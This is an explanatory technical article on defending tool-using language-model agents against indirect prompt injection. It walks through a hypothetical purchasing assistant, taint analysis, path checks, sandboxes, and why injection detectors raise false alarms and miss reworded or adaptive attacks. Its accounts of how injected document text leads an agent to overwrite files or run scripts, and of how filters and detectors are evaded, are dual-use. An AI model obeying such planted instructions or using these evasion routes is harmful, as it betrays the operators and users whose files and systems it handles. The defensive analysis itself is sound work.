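# Defence in depth for tool-using language models: why input checks, path checks and sandboxes each fall short alone

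## How a language model's text becomes an action

Defence in depth is the practice of placing several controls between an attacker and a target, so that an attacker who gets past one still has to get past another. Security specialists now recommend it for agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and reads the results. Examples include coding assistants that edit files and run tests, and assistants that sort a company's mail. Part of what an agent reads comes from people who are neither its user nor its operator, and its next action depends on everything it has read. Text written by a stranger can therefore cause an agent to change a file, query a database or run a program.

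Builders of agents usually guard against attacks with a check on incoming text, a check on file paths, and a sandbox around the programs the agent runs. Each stops some attacks and misses others. Finding out which requires tracing a piece of text from the document it arrives in to the file or program it affects.

### The agent loop

At a hypothetical company, purchasing staff use an assistant to summarise documents from suppliers. The documents are in a project folder, where the assistant may read and write files. It may also run short scripts, for instance to add up a column of prices. An employee asks for a summary of this month's offers.

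Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* gives nearly the same sequence for Claude. For the purchasing assistant it runs like this:

1. The agent's software assembles a prompt from the operator's standing instructions, a list of the available tools with the arguments each one takes, and the employee's request.
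2. The model receives the prompt as one sequence of tokens (numbers that stand for pieces of text) and produces more tokens. These form either an answer for the employee or a tool call, which is a structured request with arguments. Here the model requests a tool named `read_file` and supplies the path of the first offer.
3. Ordinary software takes the arguments out of the request and carries out the operation. It opens the file.
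4. The software adds the result, in this case the text of the offer, to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2 until the model produces an answer instead of a tool call.

The third step matters most for security. The model, in Anthropic's words, "never runs anything on its own". It produces only text, and a tool call is a short record in that text containing an identifier, the name of a tool and an object holding the input, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes. Any access to the disk goes through a program that its developers can change, and that program can refuse the request. However, the operator does not always own this program. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic's servers run the operation and usually return the output to the model before the operator's application receives anything, so the operator cannot inspect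 the result first.

The fourth step makes the prompt keep growing. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the user sees an answer. Codex replaces the history with a shorter version only when the history exceeds a size limit. A sentence from the first offer is therefore normally still in the input when the model chooses its twentieth action, which may be to write data or run a script.

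### Prompt injection

Suppose a stranger has added instructions for the assistant to one of the offers, and no employee wants them carried out. If the model follows them, they are a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. An injection is direct when the attacker types it to the agent, and indirect when it arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result, as it does here. Every supplier document, even one from an honest supplier, is untrusted data, meaning content that someone other than the user or operator could have written or altered.

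Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which is an attempt to make a model break its safety rules. The two can overlap, but an injected instruction need not ask for anything a safety rule forbids. For example, "Replace this file" is an ordinary request when the employee makes it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also point out that the same text may be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database, so the text alone does not determine how bad an injection is.

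Older software had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which a visitor types something into a web form and the database runs part of it as a command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's entry so that the database never treats the entry as a command. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, compare injection attacks on websites to an older problem of the same kind, which is that digital computers keep programs and data in the same memory. This is one root cause of software flaws.

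The cure for SQL injection does not carry over to prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a database treats commands and data differently by design. A language model only predicts the next token, and nothing in that process distinguishes an instruction from a quotation. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

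Developers label the text that a model receives. In Codex, each item of the initial prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight its content should have. Anthropic's format returns a tool result in a message with the user role, inside a block that identifies it as a tool result. These labels are useful, but they are also input to the same model, so whether it gives them proper weight depends on its training.

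Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how role labels affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each role label in turn and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from that activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening. When the model's own reasoning was correctly labelled, the classifier identified it as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. With all labels removed, the figure was 83%. Writing style thus leaves much the same trace as a label, and when the two conflicted, style had the stronger effect. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern across several models. Defenders therefore cannot depend on role labels alone, because a label in the prompt may not be reliably preserved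 inside the model.

David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", an old security term for a privileged program that someone without its privileges can trick into using them on that person's behalf. Programmers can fix a classical confused deputy, but on this account a language model can always be tricked, so they can only reduce the likelihood of an injection and the damage it can do.

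### What the attacker can and cannot do

A threat model defines what an attacker can do, and a claim that a layer works means little without one. For the purchasing assistant, the attacker can write some content that the agent will read but has no other access. The attacker has no account at the company, cannot type to the assistant or see its replies, and cannot influence its code, tools or standing instructions. The employees and their requests are honest. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call this attacker an external-content adversary and list web pages, PDFs, emails, support tickets and code repositories as the usual carriers of the content. Zhang and colleagues also assume a well-meaning user and hostile text in the responses from outside services.

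An attacker with so little access may still know a lot about the system. The source code of Codex's command-line program is public, and anyone can subscribe to a commercial assistant and study how it behaves. The threat model therefore allows for adaptive attackers, who know or probe the defence and adjust their attacks to it. Such attacks are harder to stop than a fixed collection of old injection texts.

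Chu (2026) notes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that an attacker can also plant text weeks before it has any effect if the agent keeps a memory between sessions. Even without such a memory, the supplier's document can sit unread in the folder until somebody asks for a summary.

David C writes that, in the worst case, an attacker could do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow. Someone whose only access was sending the company a PDF could then read and overwrite the files in the project folder and run scripts on the company's machine.

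### Input checks, path checks and sandboxes

A layer is one control that can stop an attack at one point. An **input check** examines text before the model reads it. In the example, it would inspect each offer after the software opens the file and before the text joins the prompt. Some input checks search for known phrases, and others use a second model trained to recognise injections. An input check can validate a document, which means accepting or rejecting it by a stated rule without changing it. It can also sanitise the document by removing or rewriting the suspicious part to make it harmless, in which case the model reads something other than what the supplier sent.

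Every check needs a rule about what may pass, such as a blocklist, which forbids only what is on it, or an allowlist, which permits only what is on it. An allowlist stops unforeseen attacks by default, but someone has to write down everything legitimate. That is feasible for file types or network addresses but not for the prose of a sales offer, so checks on free text tend to work like blocklists. David C advises being wary of such filters because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

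A **path check** tests whether the location named in a file request lies where the agent may read or write. It runs after the model has produced the tool call and before the software accesses the disk. Most systems accept several spellings of the same location, so the check should first reduce the path to one standard form (canonicalisation). An allowlist containing only the project folder is practical here. If the stranger's paragraph leads the model to overwrite a file inside that folder, the write still goes ahead, because the check tests only the location and not the reason for the request.

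A **sandbox** is an environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. Programmers call the machine and programs outside it the host. A sandbox suits the assistant's scripts because its limits apply to what a script attempts when it runs, which can include many things that are not clear from its text. But a sandbox limits only the programs that run inside it. The one Bolin describes covers only the tool Codex uses to run shell commands. Tools from other suppliers, which users attach through a common standard called MCP (the Model Context Protocol), run outside it and have to enforce their own limits. An agent can therefore have a sandbox even though most of its tools run without one.

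### What "defence in depth" claims

Wellock (2016), a historian at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traces the phrase "defence in depth" to the French and German armies of the First World War, which replaced the single front line with a deep system of connected trenches and strong points to prevent a breakthrough. Such a defence deliberately gives up ground so that the attack slows and weakens as it advances, which gives the defender time to strike back.

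The phrase came into computing through the US National Security Agency, which first adopted the strategy to protect mainframes, according to the US government notice *Assumption Buster Workshop* (Federal Register, 2011). The agency's later short paper *Defense in Depth*, from about 2000 or later, argues that even the best products have weaknesses and an adversary will eventually find one, so several mechanisms should stand between the adversary and the target. Each mechanism must present a different obstacle, and each should detect attacks as well as block them. People often omit these two conditions when they repeat the advice. The US standards institute NIST gives a looser official definition in its glossary entry *defense-in-depth*, which describes people, technology and operations working together "to establish variable barriers across multiple layers and missions of the organization".

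The agency claims only that additional obstacles of the right kind lower an attacker's chance of success, or make the attack require more resources than it is worth. In the paper, it gives no figure for this effect and does not guarantee safety. How much protection a second layer adds depends on whether the layers fail on the same attacks. The claim also doesn't justify leaving a known flaw in place because another control sits in front of it.

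Critics have mostly criticised a bolder version of the claim. The 2011 notice invited experts to debate whether the strategy was a smart investment, and the officials behind it suggested that layering might best be seen as "a practical way to defer harm rather than a means to security". They cited a decade of intrusions into US defence systems by adversaries who could shape an attack to pass every layer. The notice was meant to provoke and contained no measurements, but its point about shaping attacks applies directly to an adaptive attacker.

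Small (2011), in a certification paper also titled *Defense in Depth*, objected to borrowing the idea from the military. Small argued that layers are only one part of the military strategy, which relies on a counter-attack to finish off a weakened enemy, and that a private company has neither the means nor the legal right to launch one. This objection is sound, because delaying an attacker helps only if somebody uses the time. Small also claimed that layering as practised leaves organisations more vulnerable, but a list of organisations that had layers and suffered breaches does not show this. For an agent, the nearest thing to a counter-attack is a person or a monitor that detects refused tool calls and stops the run. Defenders cannot respond this way when an agent makes hundreds of calls unwatched.

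A count of layers is meaningful only for a particular route from the place where untrusted data enters to the place where it does harm. Suppose the stranger's paragraph asks the purchasing assistant to change a figure in a competitor's offer in the same folder. The path check approves the location. The sandbox doesn't apply, because it covers scripts and this change goes through the ordinary file-writing tool. Apart from the model's own training, only the input check could stop the change, so the company has one layer against this harm even though it installed three.

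## Where untrusted data enters and where it does harm

Only one of the purchasing company's three layers protected against a changed price, because the other two were not on the route that the stranger's text took. A developer therefore has to trace that route before adding a fix. Security engineers describe it by its two ends, the source and the sink. A source is where untrusted data enters the system. A sink is an operation that does harm if an attacker controls its arguments, such as running code or writing a file. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) applies both terms to agents, counting any tool whose result may contain an attacker's content as a source and any tool whose use may affect security as a sink. In the purchasing assistant, `read_file` is a source, and the tools that write files and run scripts are sinks.

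*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collects 53 reported flaws in 45 MCP servers, the programs that supply outside tools to an agent. In 43 of the 53, untrusted input could reach a sensitive operation such as a shell command, a file access or a database query. The average repair changed about 200 lines across three files, so a fix in the wrong place takes a lot of work to move.

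### Taint analysis

Taint analysis follows untrusted data through a program. A tool marks the data as tainted where it enters, along with everything the program computes from it. If tainted data reaches a sink without first going through a step that makes it safe, the tool reports a problem. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) traces the method to compiler security research of the 1970s.

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that does this for agents written in Python. It marks function parameters, the return values of model calls and data from web requests as tainted. It then builds a graph of how values move through the function and searches for a path from a tainted value to a dangerous operation, such as executing a string as code. If the value passes through a recognised safeguard, such as a parameterised query, the scanner cuts the finding's confidence score to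 a fifth. On the researchers' own benchmark, it found all 19 flaws involving injection or code execution. But it follows data only within a single function, and the average repair in Shi and colleagues' collection changed more than five functions.

Agent Audit reads code without running it, so in principle it can check routes that no user has taken. *Beyond Pattern Matching* proposes a version that works while the agent runs. Each piece of text would carry a record of its origin, and the software would raise an error if tainted text reached a tool call. This would catch only the routes the agent takes, and the design is untested so far.

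A tool can contain a sink without being vulnerable. Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, compares three tools that contain the same operation for running a command. The first runs whatever text the agent supplies, the second replaces that text with a constant so that it never reaches the command, and the third accepts only commands on an allowlist. A search for the operation alone would return all three. Cui's scanner found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 agent repositories and recovered a path from a source for 41% of them. It examines only nearby code, so it may have missed paths to the rest. Cui also reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in controlled tests. One was a confirmed vulnerability and one was awaiting disclosure. The other 20 could not be called vulnerabilities because of existing protections or conditions of use.

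### From a supplier's offer to a file or a script

A trust boundary is a line across which data or requests pass between parts that the operator trusts to different degrees. The stranger's paragraph crosses several of them in the purchasing assistant:

1. The offer arrives in the project folder. It now sits on a company disk, which does not make its content any more trustworthy.
2. The assistant calls `read_file`, and its software adds the text to the prompt. The stranger's words now stand beside the operator's instructions and the employee's request.
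3. The model produces a tool call. A call to write a file has a path and some content as its arguments, and a call to run a script has the text of the script. The offer may have influenced any of these.
4. Ordinary software, which has access to the disk, acts on the arguments.
5. If the model asked for a script, the script runs in the sandbox. Whatever the sandbox permits can affect the host.

The route forks at step 3, so the company has two sinks to protect. The route can also loop. If the assistant saves its summary in the project folder and reads it again next month, the summary is a new source, and neither its name nor its location shows that a supplier's text shaped it. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) accordingly lists operations that write to an agent's memory as sinks, along with prompt templates and the more obvious operations that run shell commands. It also counts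 the arguments a model produces as a source, which is the right view for a developer who maintains only the file-writing tool and can't control what happens before the call.

### Five places for a fix

A developer can place a fix at the source, between the source and the sink, or at the sink. They can also remove the route between the two, or contain the damage after the sink has acted. The information available differs at each position.

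| Position | Example in the purchasing assistant | What is known there | What cannot be known there |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the source | Scan each offer as the assistant opens it | Where the text came from, and its exact wording | What the model will make of it, and which tool will receive the result |
| Between source and sink | Compare each tool call with the employee's request | The task, the documents read so far and the proposed action | Which text caused the call, and how later code will alter its arguments |
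| At the sink | Check the final path just before opening the file | The exact operation and its arguments | Who wanted the operation, and why |
| Deleting the route | Withdraw the file-writing tool | That this route no longer exists | Which future tasks will need the tool |
| After the sink | Run scripts in a sandbox and keep backups | What the script actually attempts | Whether a permitted action serves the employee or the stranger |

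The origin of a piece of text is easiest to establish when it enters the system and hard to recover later, because the model combines everything it reads. It is therefore worth recording which supplier sent each offer when the offer arrives. Cleaning the text at that point is less reliable, because text that is harmless to one tool may be dangerous to another.

Shi and colleagues tested a fix between source and sink. They added warnings about each tool's risks to the description given to the model, and had the model review each call before it ran. In tests with 792 attack prompts on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the share of successful attempts fell from 57% to 0.04%. However, a warning about the wrong kind of flaw, without the review step, also reduced it to 10%, which suggests that much of the effect came from general caution. They reported only how often attacks succeeded, not how many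 legitimate calls the extra caution blocked. The fix also leaves the decision to the model that the attacker is trying to mislead.

Removing the route from untrusted data to a harmful operation leaves an attacker no defence to bypass. For example, summarising offers requires only reading several files and writing one, so the company could remove the general file-writing tool and have ordinary code save the model's answer under a fixed name. Employees could then no longer ask the assistant to edit other documents. Containment keeps such features and also limits the damage from undiscovered flaws, but it takes effect only after the attacker has gained control of the operation.

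Developers seldom fix a flaw by removing the vulnerable feature or isolating it. In 36 of the 41 repairs that Shi and colleagues examined, developers rewrote the unsafe code or sanitised its input. They removed the feature in three cases and moved it into an isolated environment in two. Four of the 41 repairs left the flaw exploitable.

### Two tests of a well-placed check

A check must receive the value in the form that the sink will interpret. If a path check examines the path as the model wrote it, and later code expands an abbreviation or follows a link to another folder, the software opens a different location from the one the check approved. An input check on the offers likewise cannot vet the path passed to the file-writing tool, because the model composes that path after the check has run.

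Placing a check close to the sink makes a correct check possible, but the rule it applies can still be poor. One of the servers in Shi and colleagues' collection fetches web pages and converts them to text, and attackers could make it fetch pages from the server's internal network. Its developers added a check just before the fetch to reject private addresses. A user then pointed out that the rule was minimal and had inherited known bypasses from an earlier project.

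Every route to the sink must also pass through the check. Security engineers have called this requirement complete mediation since the 1970s. It applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal use. It is also a reason to distrust software that saves time by reusing an earlier approval, because permissions may have changed since.

The purchasing assistant fails this test if its path check sits inside the file-writing tool, because a script can bypass the check by writing to the disk without calling that tool. The company could repeat the rule in the sandbox's settings, or enforce it through the operating system's file permissions, which apply to both the tool and the script. It would have to do this again each time somebody attached a new tool that can write files.

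Even a check that passes both tests can approve a harmful action, such as the change to a competitor's offer. That change is harmful because a stranger chose the location, even though the location is permitted.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the same problem in a program that contained no language model. Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, let its customers run a compiler. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory because it kept a file of usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one customer who had learned the name of the billing file entered that. The customer did not have permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

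Hardy considers several checks that programmers might add to the compiler. It could refuse to write to other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to its own directory, but some people were entitled to write there, and the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote this part of the code. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to add each new one to the list of forbidden names. The output code was correct when it was written, but became unsafe when the operators gave the compiler an additional permission.

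In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had authority from two parties, the customer and the operators, but no way to specify which authority it was using for a given file. The operating system checked only whether the compiler could write to the file under either one. Hardy's remedy is a capability, a token that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use that one for debugging output and its own for statistics. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

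The purchasing assistant has the same problem as Tymshare's compiler, but it is harder to fix. The compiler received the customer's file name through a separate input, so its programmers could have attached the customer's authority to it. The assistant receives the employee's request and the supplier's text in a single prompt. When the model produces a path, the file-writing tool has no record of whether it came from the employee or the supplier.

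### When a model lies on the route

Conventional taint analysis works by reading the code. If a program joins two strings, the result carries any taint from either, and if it replaces a string with a constant, the taint ends there. For library functions whose code is impractical to analyse, analysts write a data-flow summary, a short statement of which inputs can affect the output. They can't write one for a language model by reading its code, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of learned parameters and on the rest of the prompt.

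A model's output depends on its input but need not repeat it word for word, so searching a tool call for the supplier's exact words will miss a paraphrase or a translation. Cai and colleagues call the flow explicit if a source's content appears in the sink's arguments, even in different words, and implicit if the source only affects the decision to act. For example, an offer priced in dollars might lead the assistant to run a currency script that contains no words from the offer. A third kind of flow passes through stored memory and reaches a sink in a later session.

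Cai and colleagues' tool, NeuroTaint, detects implicit flows by removing the suspect source or replacing it with neutral text, then estimating whether the agent would still have made the call. On their own benchmark of 400 scenarios, 92% of the flows it reported were real, and it found 94% of the real ones. It works on the log of a finished run, so it can be used to explain incidents but not to stop them.

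Treating all model output as tainted is simpler than distinguishing tainted output from clean, and it is the right assumption for a design review. It misses no flow through the model, and it prompts the developer to ask what each sink would do with hostile arguments. But it is too broad as a rule for blocking actions. Once the assistant has read one offer, every later tool call is tainted, including the one that saves the summary the employee asked for. Cai and colleagues make the same point about a research agent, where a rule that flags every path from a web page to a report will catch a malicious case but also flag ordinary research.

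### Predicting which inputs reach the output

Two papers from 2026 with the same lead author try to supply the missing data-flow summary. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, write a model call as

o = M(T[p₁, …, pₙ])

where T is a prompt template, p₁ to pₙ are the values that the program inserts into it, M is the model and o is its output. For each value, the question is whether its content shows up in o. Their method, PRISM, sorts pairs of inserted value and output into 25 categories. The categories reflect how much of the value survives, from an exact copy through a paraphrase or a summary to a single score or nothing at all. They also reflect whether the output is prose, structured data or something a computer can execute. Four categories, which cover ignored values, refusals and cases where the model lacked the information or ability to respond,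 count as not reaching the output. Any doubtful case counts as reaching it.

The researchers collected 8,119 such pairs by reconstructing model calls from open-source Python programs. Three language models assigned the categories, and their labels agreed well beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In 7% of the pairs, nothing from the value reached the output.

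They then tested whether PRISM helps to find dangerous routes. They took 353 pairs of an inserted value and a sink from 62 files. Human reviewers judged that in 110 of these pairs, an attacker who controlled the value could influence what reached the sink.

| Method | Share of alarms that were correct | Share of real flows found | F1 (combined score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all model output as tainted | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
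| Ask a language model directly (best of four) | 58.1% | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| PRISM (best of four) | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% |

The error rate is uncertain, because the paper's error analysis lists 17 missed flows and 17 false alarms, which do not match these percentages. The categories also account for only part of the reduction in false alarms. PRISM first discards values that did not reach the output, then has a language model trace the ordinary code from the output to the sink. Only 30 of the 353 combinations had the label for an ignored value, and the other three labels that lead to a discard were even rarer. Most of the reduction must therefore come from tracing the code after the model call. A developer can do much of that tracing without predicting anything about the model.

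PRISM also classified six published flaws in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, before and after their repair, and was right in all 12 cases. But the verdict after each repair depended on how the model responded to one recorded attack, which it ignored in five cases and refused in the sixth. The model might respond differently if the attack were reworded. A classification based on one input and one output is therefore not enough for a security decision, which has to cover every text an attacker might send.

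In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead measure attention inside the model, the mechanism by which a transformer (the usual design for language models) moves information between positions in a text. They prove that a small change to an inserted value can affect the output only through attention to that value. This result does not show which values matter, because a model can attend to text without using it. They also prove that a value can determine the output even when the recorded attention to it is extremely weak.

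Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate that a value was used. It then sets its threshold on further labelled calls, so that on average it misses no more than a chosen share of the values that reached the output. The researchers tested it on four small open models, using model calls from 2,103 groups of related repositories not used in training. Its average F1 score across values that did and did not reach the output was between 81% and 87%, compared with about 47% for reporting every value as reaching the output. With the threshold set to miss 1% of the values that reached the output, Sightline missed about 1% and cleared 44% to 66% of those that had not.

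That gain is smaller than it may appear, because only 12% to 14% of the values in these programs did not reach the output. Sightline therefore correctly removed the taint from roughly 5% to 9% of all values. The rest stayed tainted, nearly always because the model had used them.

Xu, Li and colleagues also tested Sightline on 120 tool-call steps by an agent under attack, from the AgentDojo benchmark. With a looser target of 5% missed flows, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary taint labels. A policy that blocked any consequential action with an untrusted label still stopped all 34 attack calls. With so few attacks, this result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%.

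Sightline's guarantee holds on average, and only if new calls resemble those used to set the threshold. An adaptive attacker has an incentive to send text that does not resemble them. Errors also cluster in the model's most confident outputs, where Sightline missed 10% of the real flows in a separate test on one model with a 5% target. Short decisions, such as the choice of a category, are often among these outputs. The inserted values were plausible reconstructions by a language model, since the researchers could not record real ones at scale. The reference labels came from three language models following the procedure developed for PRISM, so the two papers' results are not independent evidence for each other.

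These predictors can reduce false alarms, but they err too often to justify removing a check in front of a dangerous sink. Even a perfect predictor would not solve the purchasing company's problem. It would correctly classify the summary as tainted, because a summary of the offers has to contain what the suppliers wrote. The company needs a rule for each argument of the file-writing tool, so that suppliers can influence the summary's content but not where the assistant saves it. Information-flow designs for agents enforce such rules. For a single summary file, the company can do so by fixing the path before the assistant opens the first offer.

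## Checking text before the model reads it

In the purchasing assistant, an input check would run each time `read_file` returns an offer. Developers can add one without changing the model or the tools, which makes it the easiest of the three layers to install. But most of its failures occur because it has to predict from the text alone what a model will do after reading it.

### Pattern filters, detectors and marking

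A pattern filter searches text for phrases on a list, usually allowing for some variants, and reports a match or no match. It is ordinary software and very fast. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases, because trained models would have cost too much at that scale. Rewording an attack can get it past this kind of filter. *Beyond Pattern Matching* tested one open-source pattern list on 8,276 attack prompts from three outside benchmarks. The list caught about 92% of the prompts that openly told a model to drop its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler indirect ones that avoided such wording.

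A trained detector is a classifier that has learned from examples labelled harmless or malicious. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the software drops the text or stops the task. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compares 15 of these detectors. All but two have fewer than 400 million parameters, which is small for a language model. They read between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time, so the software must cut a long document short or split it into windows.

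Other detectors use a language model more directly. Some prompt a general-purpose model to classify whether a text contains an injection. Others measure perplexity, which is how improbable the text is according to a model, so they catch gibberish but miss injections written in fluent prose. A third type gives a model a dummy task together with the suspect text and flags the text if the model fails the task.

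With marking, the software puts delimiters around the untrusted text or repeats the user's request after it when assembling the prompt. This is meant to help the model follow the user's request rather than instructions in the untrusted text, but it doesn't produce a verdict on whether that text is malicious. David C thinks these techniques make injection harder. However, they depend on the model's training, as role labels do.

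### One sentence, two tasks

Suppose an offer contains the sentence "Replace last month's price list with this one." If the employee has asked for a summary, the assistant should mention the sentence and leave the old list alone. If the employee has asked it to update the folder according to the suppliers' notices, it should replace the list. A detector that sees only the offer gives the same score in both cases, so its result is wrong for one of the tasks wherever the threshold is set.

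In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They sorted users' requests by how much each one leaves to the document. Some requests specify everything, while others name the action but take a detail from the document, such as the amount of a bill. The most open requests leave the action to the document, as when a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list. Without any defence, a fixed set of attacks on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, succeeded in 87.5% of cases with the most open requests. The figures for the other two groups were 63.9% and 43.3%. The difference remained with a detector called PIGuard in place. Attacks adapted to get past it succeeded in 54.2% of cases with the most open requests and 17.3% with fully specified ones.

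One remedy is to tell the detector what the user asked for. Liu gave this information to two general-purpose models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless texts, they caught 54% to 78% of injections on two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best dedicated detector caught. Liu also passed the user's request to a small detector whose software accepts one. On one benchmark, the share of harmless texts it flagged rose from 4% to 70%, but its makers do not document this use and may never have trained it for the purpose. A larger model would probably judge better, but the attacker's text could mislead it too.

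An input check for a language model has to recognise hostile data. A database that uses parameterised queries does not, because it will not execute the data. David C gives a second example from hardware, where some processors tag regions of memory with their purpose and enforce the separation, which also prevents them from executing hostile data.

David C's concern about comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is partly based on SQL injection's history. Attackers have used SQL injection since the 1990s, and it peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. It became rare only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. Developers who expect prompt injection to follow the same course may connect models to valuable systems while they wait for a fix that may not come. David C advises them to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt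 injection and, if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, to consider not using a language model for it.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if very few documents contain an attack. Let r be the share of documents that contain an injection, d the share of those that the detector flags, and f the share of harmless documents that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are real is then

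d·r / (d·r + f·(1 − r))

Suppose the purchasing company scans 10,000 documents a month and ten of them contain an injection. Its detector finds 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. Each month it flags nine or ten injections and about 100 harmless documents, so only about 9% of its alarms are real. Staff who have to open about eleven flagged documents to find one real attack may soon stop looking carefully.

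The figure of 10 in 10,000 is invented, and it would be far too high for ordinary web pages. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 of the pages they searched, or about 8 per million. The true number is larger, since they could find only the phrases on their list, but many of the confirmed cases were attempts by website owners to deter or detect AI systems. At 8 per million, roughly one in 1,300 of the alarms from the company's detector would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about 8 harmless pages per million, instead of about 10,000.

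The pattern search came close to that standard. It flagged 20,350 pages, of which about 10,700 were false alarms, or 9 per million pages searched. A filter can raise so few false alarms because it looks for so little, and nobody knows how many reworded injections this search missed.

Trained detectors do much worse. Liu ran the 15 detectors on tool outputs from simulated agent tasks that contained no attacks. The share they flagged ranged from none to over 90%. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the outputs on the AgentDojo benchmark. Because an agent reads several outputs per task, this would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. PIGuard flagged a message confirming a password change with a score of 1.00. Two detectors flagged none of the 339 AgentDojo outputs, but a sample of that size can't rule out a true rate of almost 1%.

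Long documents make false alarms more likely. If the software splits a document into N windows and flags the whole document when any window exceeds the threshold, a false-alarm rate of p per window becomes 1 − (1 − p)^N for the document. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) applies this formula to a 2,000-word document with 402 windows. At 1% per window, the detector would flag 98% of harmless documents of that length. The formula assumes that false alarms in different windows are independent. Overlapping windows tend to trigger together, which would lower the figure, but a threshold chosen on short messages will still be too sensitive for long documents.

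False alarms are also concentrated in text about security. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that detectors scored harmless texts with security-related vocabulary as near-certain attacks, and that changing the threshold did not remove the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. In *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google reports that most of the initial matches in a search of the public web were harmless, and many of these were in research papers and articles about prompt injection. The purchasing company's security training material could set off its detector.

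### How much a detector still catches

An operator can reduce false alarms by raising a detector's threshold, but the detector will then miss more attacks. Liu compared detectors after setting each one's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. The tests used three benchmarks: BIPIA, which plants instructions in emails, tables and answers to coding questions; AgentDojo, which simulates office, travel and banking tasks; and τ-bench, a customer service simulation to which Liu added injections.

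| Detector | Caught on BIPIA | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100% |

A company that chose its detector by BIPIA scores would pick PIGuard, which misses nearly every injection on AgentDojo at this setting. Liu found the likely reason in PIGuard's published training data, which contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The same data contains 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those containing other attacks, so training on the wording did not help when the surrounding text was of an unfamiliar kind. Horizon-Labs, which led on both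 agent benchmarks, was trained on injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu checked the five of its training sources most likely to contain the benchmarks' attacks and found no copies.

The purchasing company should therefore test a detector on its own suppliers' documents. The false-alarm rate from such a test is more dependable than the detection rate, because the detectors ranked similarly by false alarms on the two agent benchmarks but not by detection. Liu describes the detection figures as upper bounds because all the attacks were fixed in advance.

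### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Four of the defences were stand-alone detectors. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of these and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. The researchers gave their attackers a lot of computing power and let them see the detector's score, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail at all, however much computation that took.

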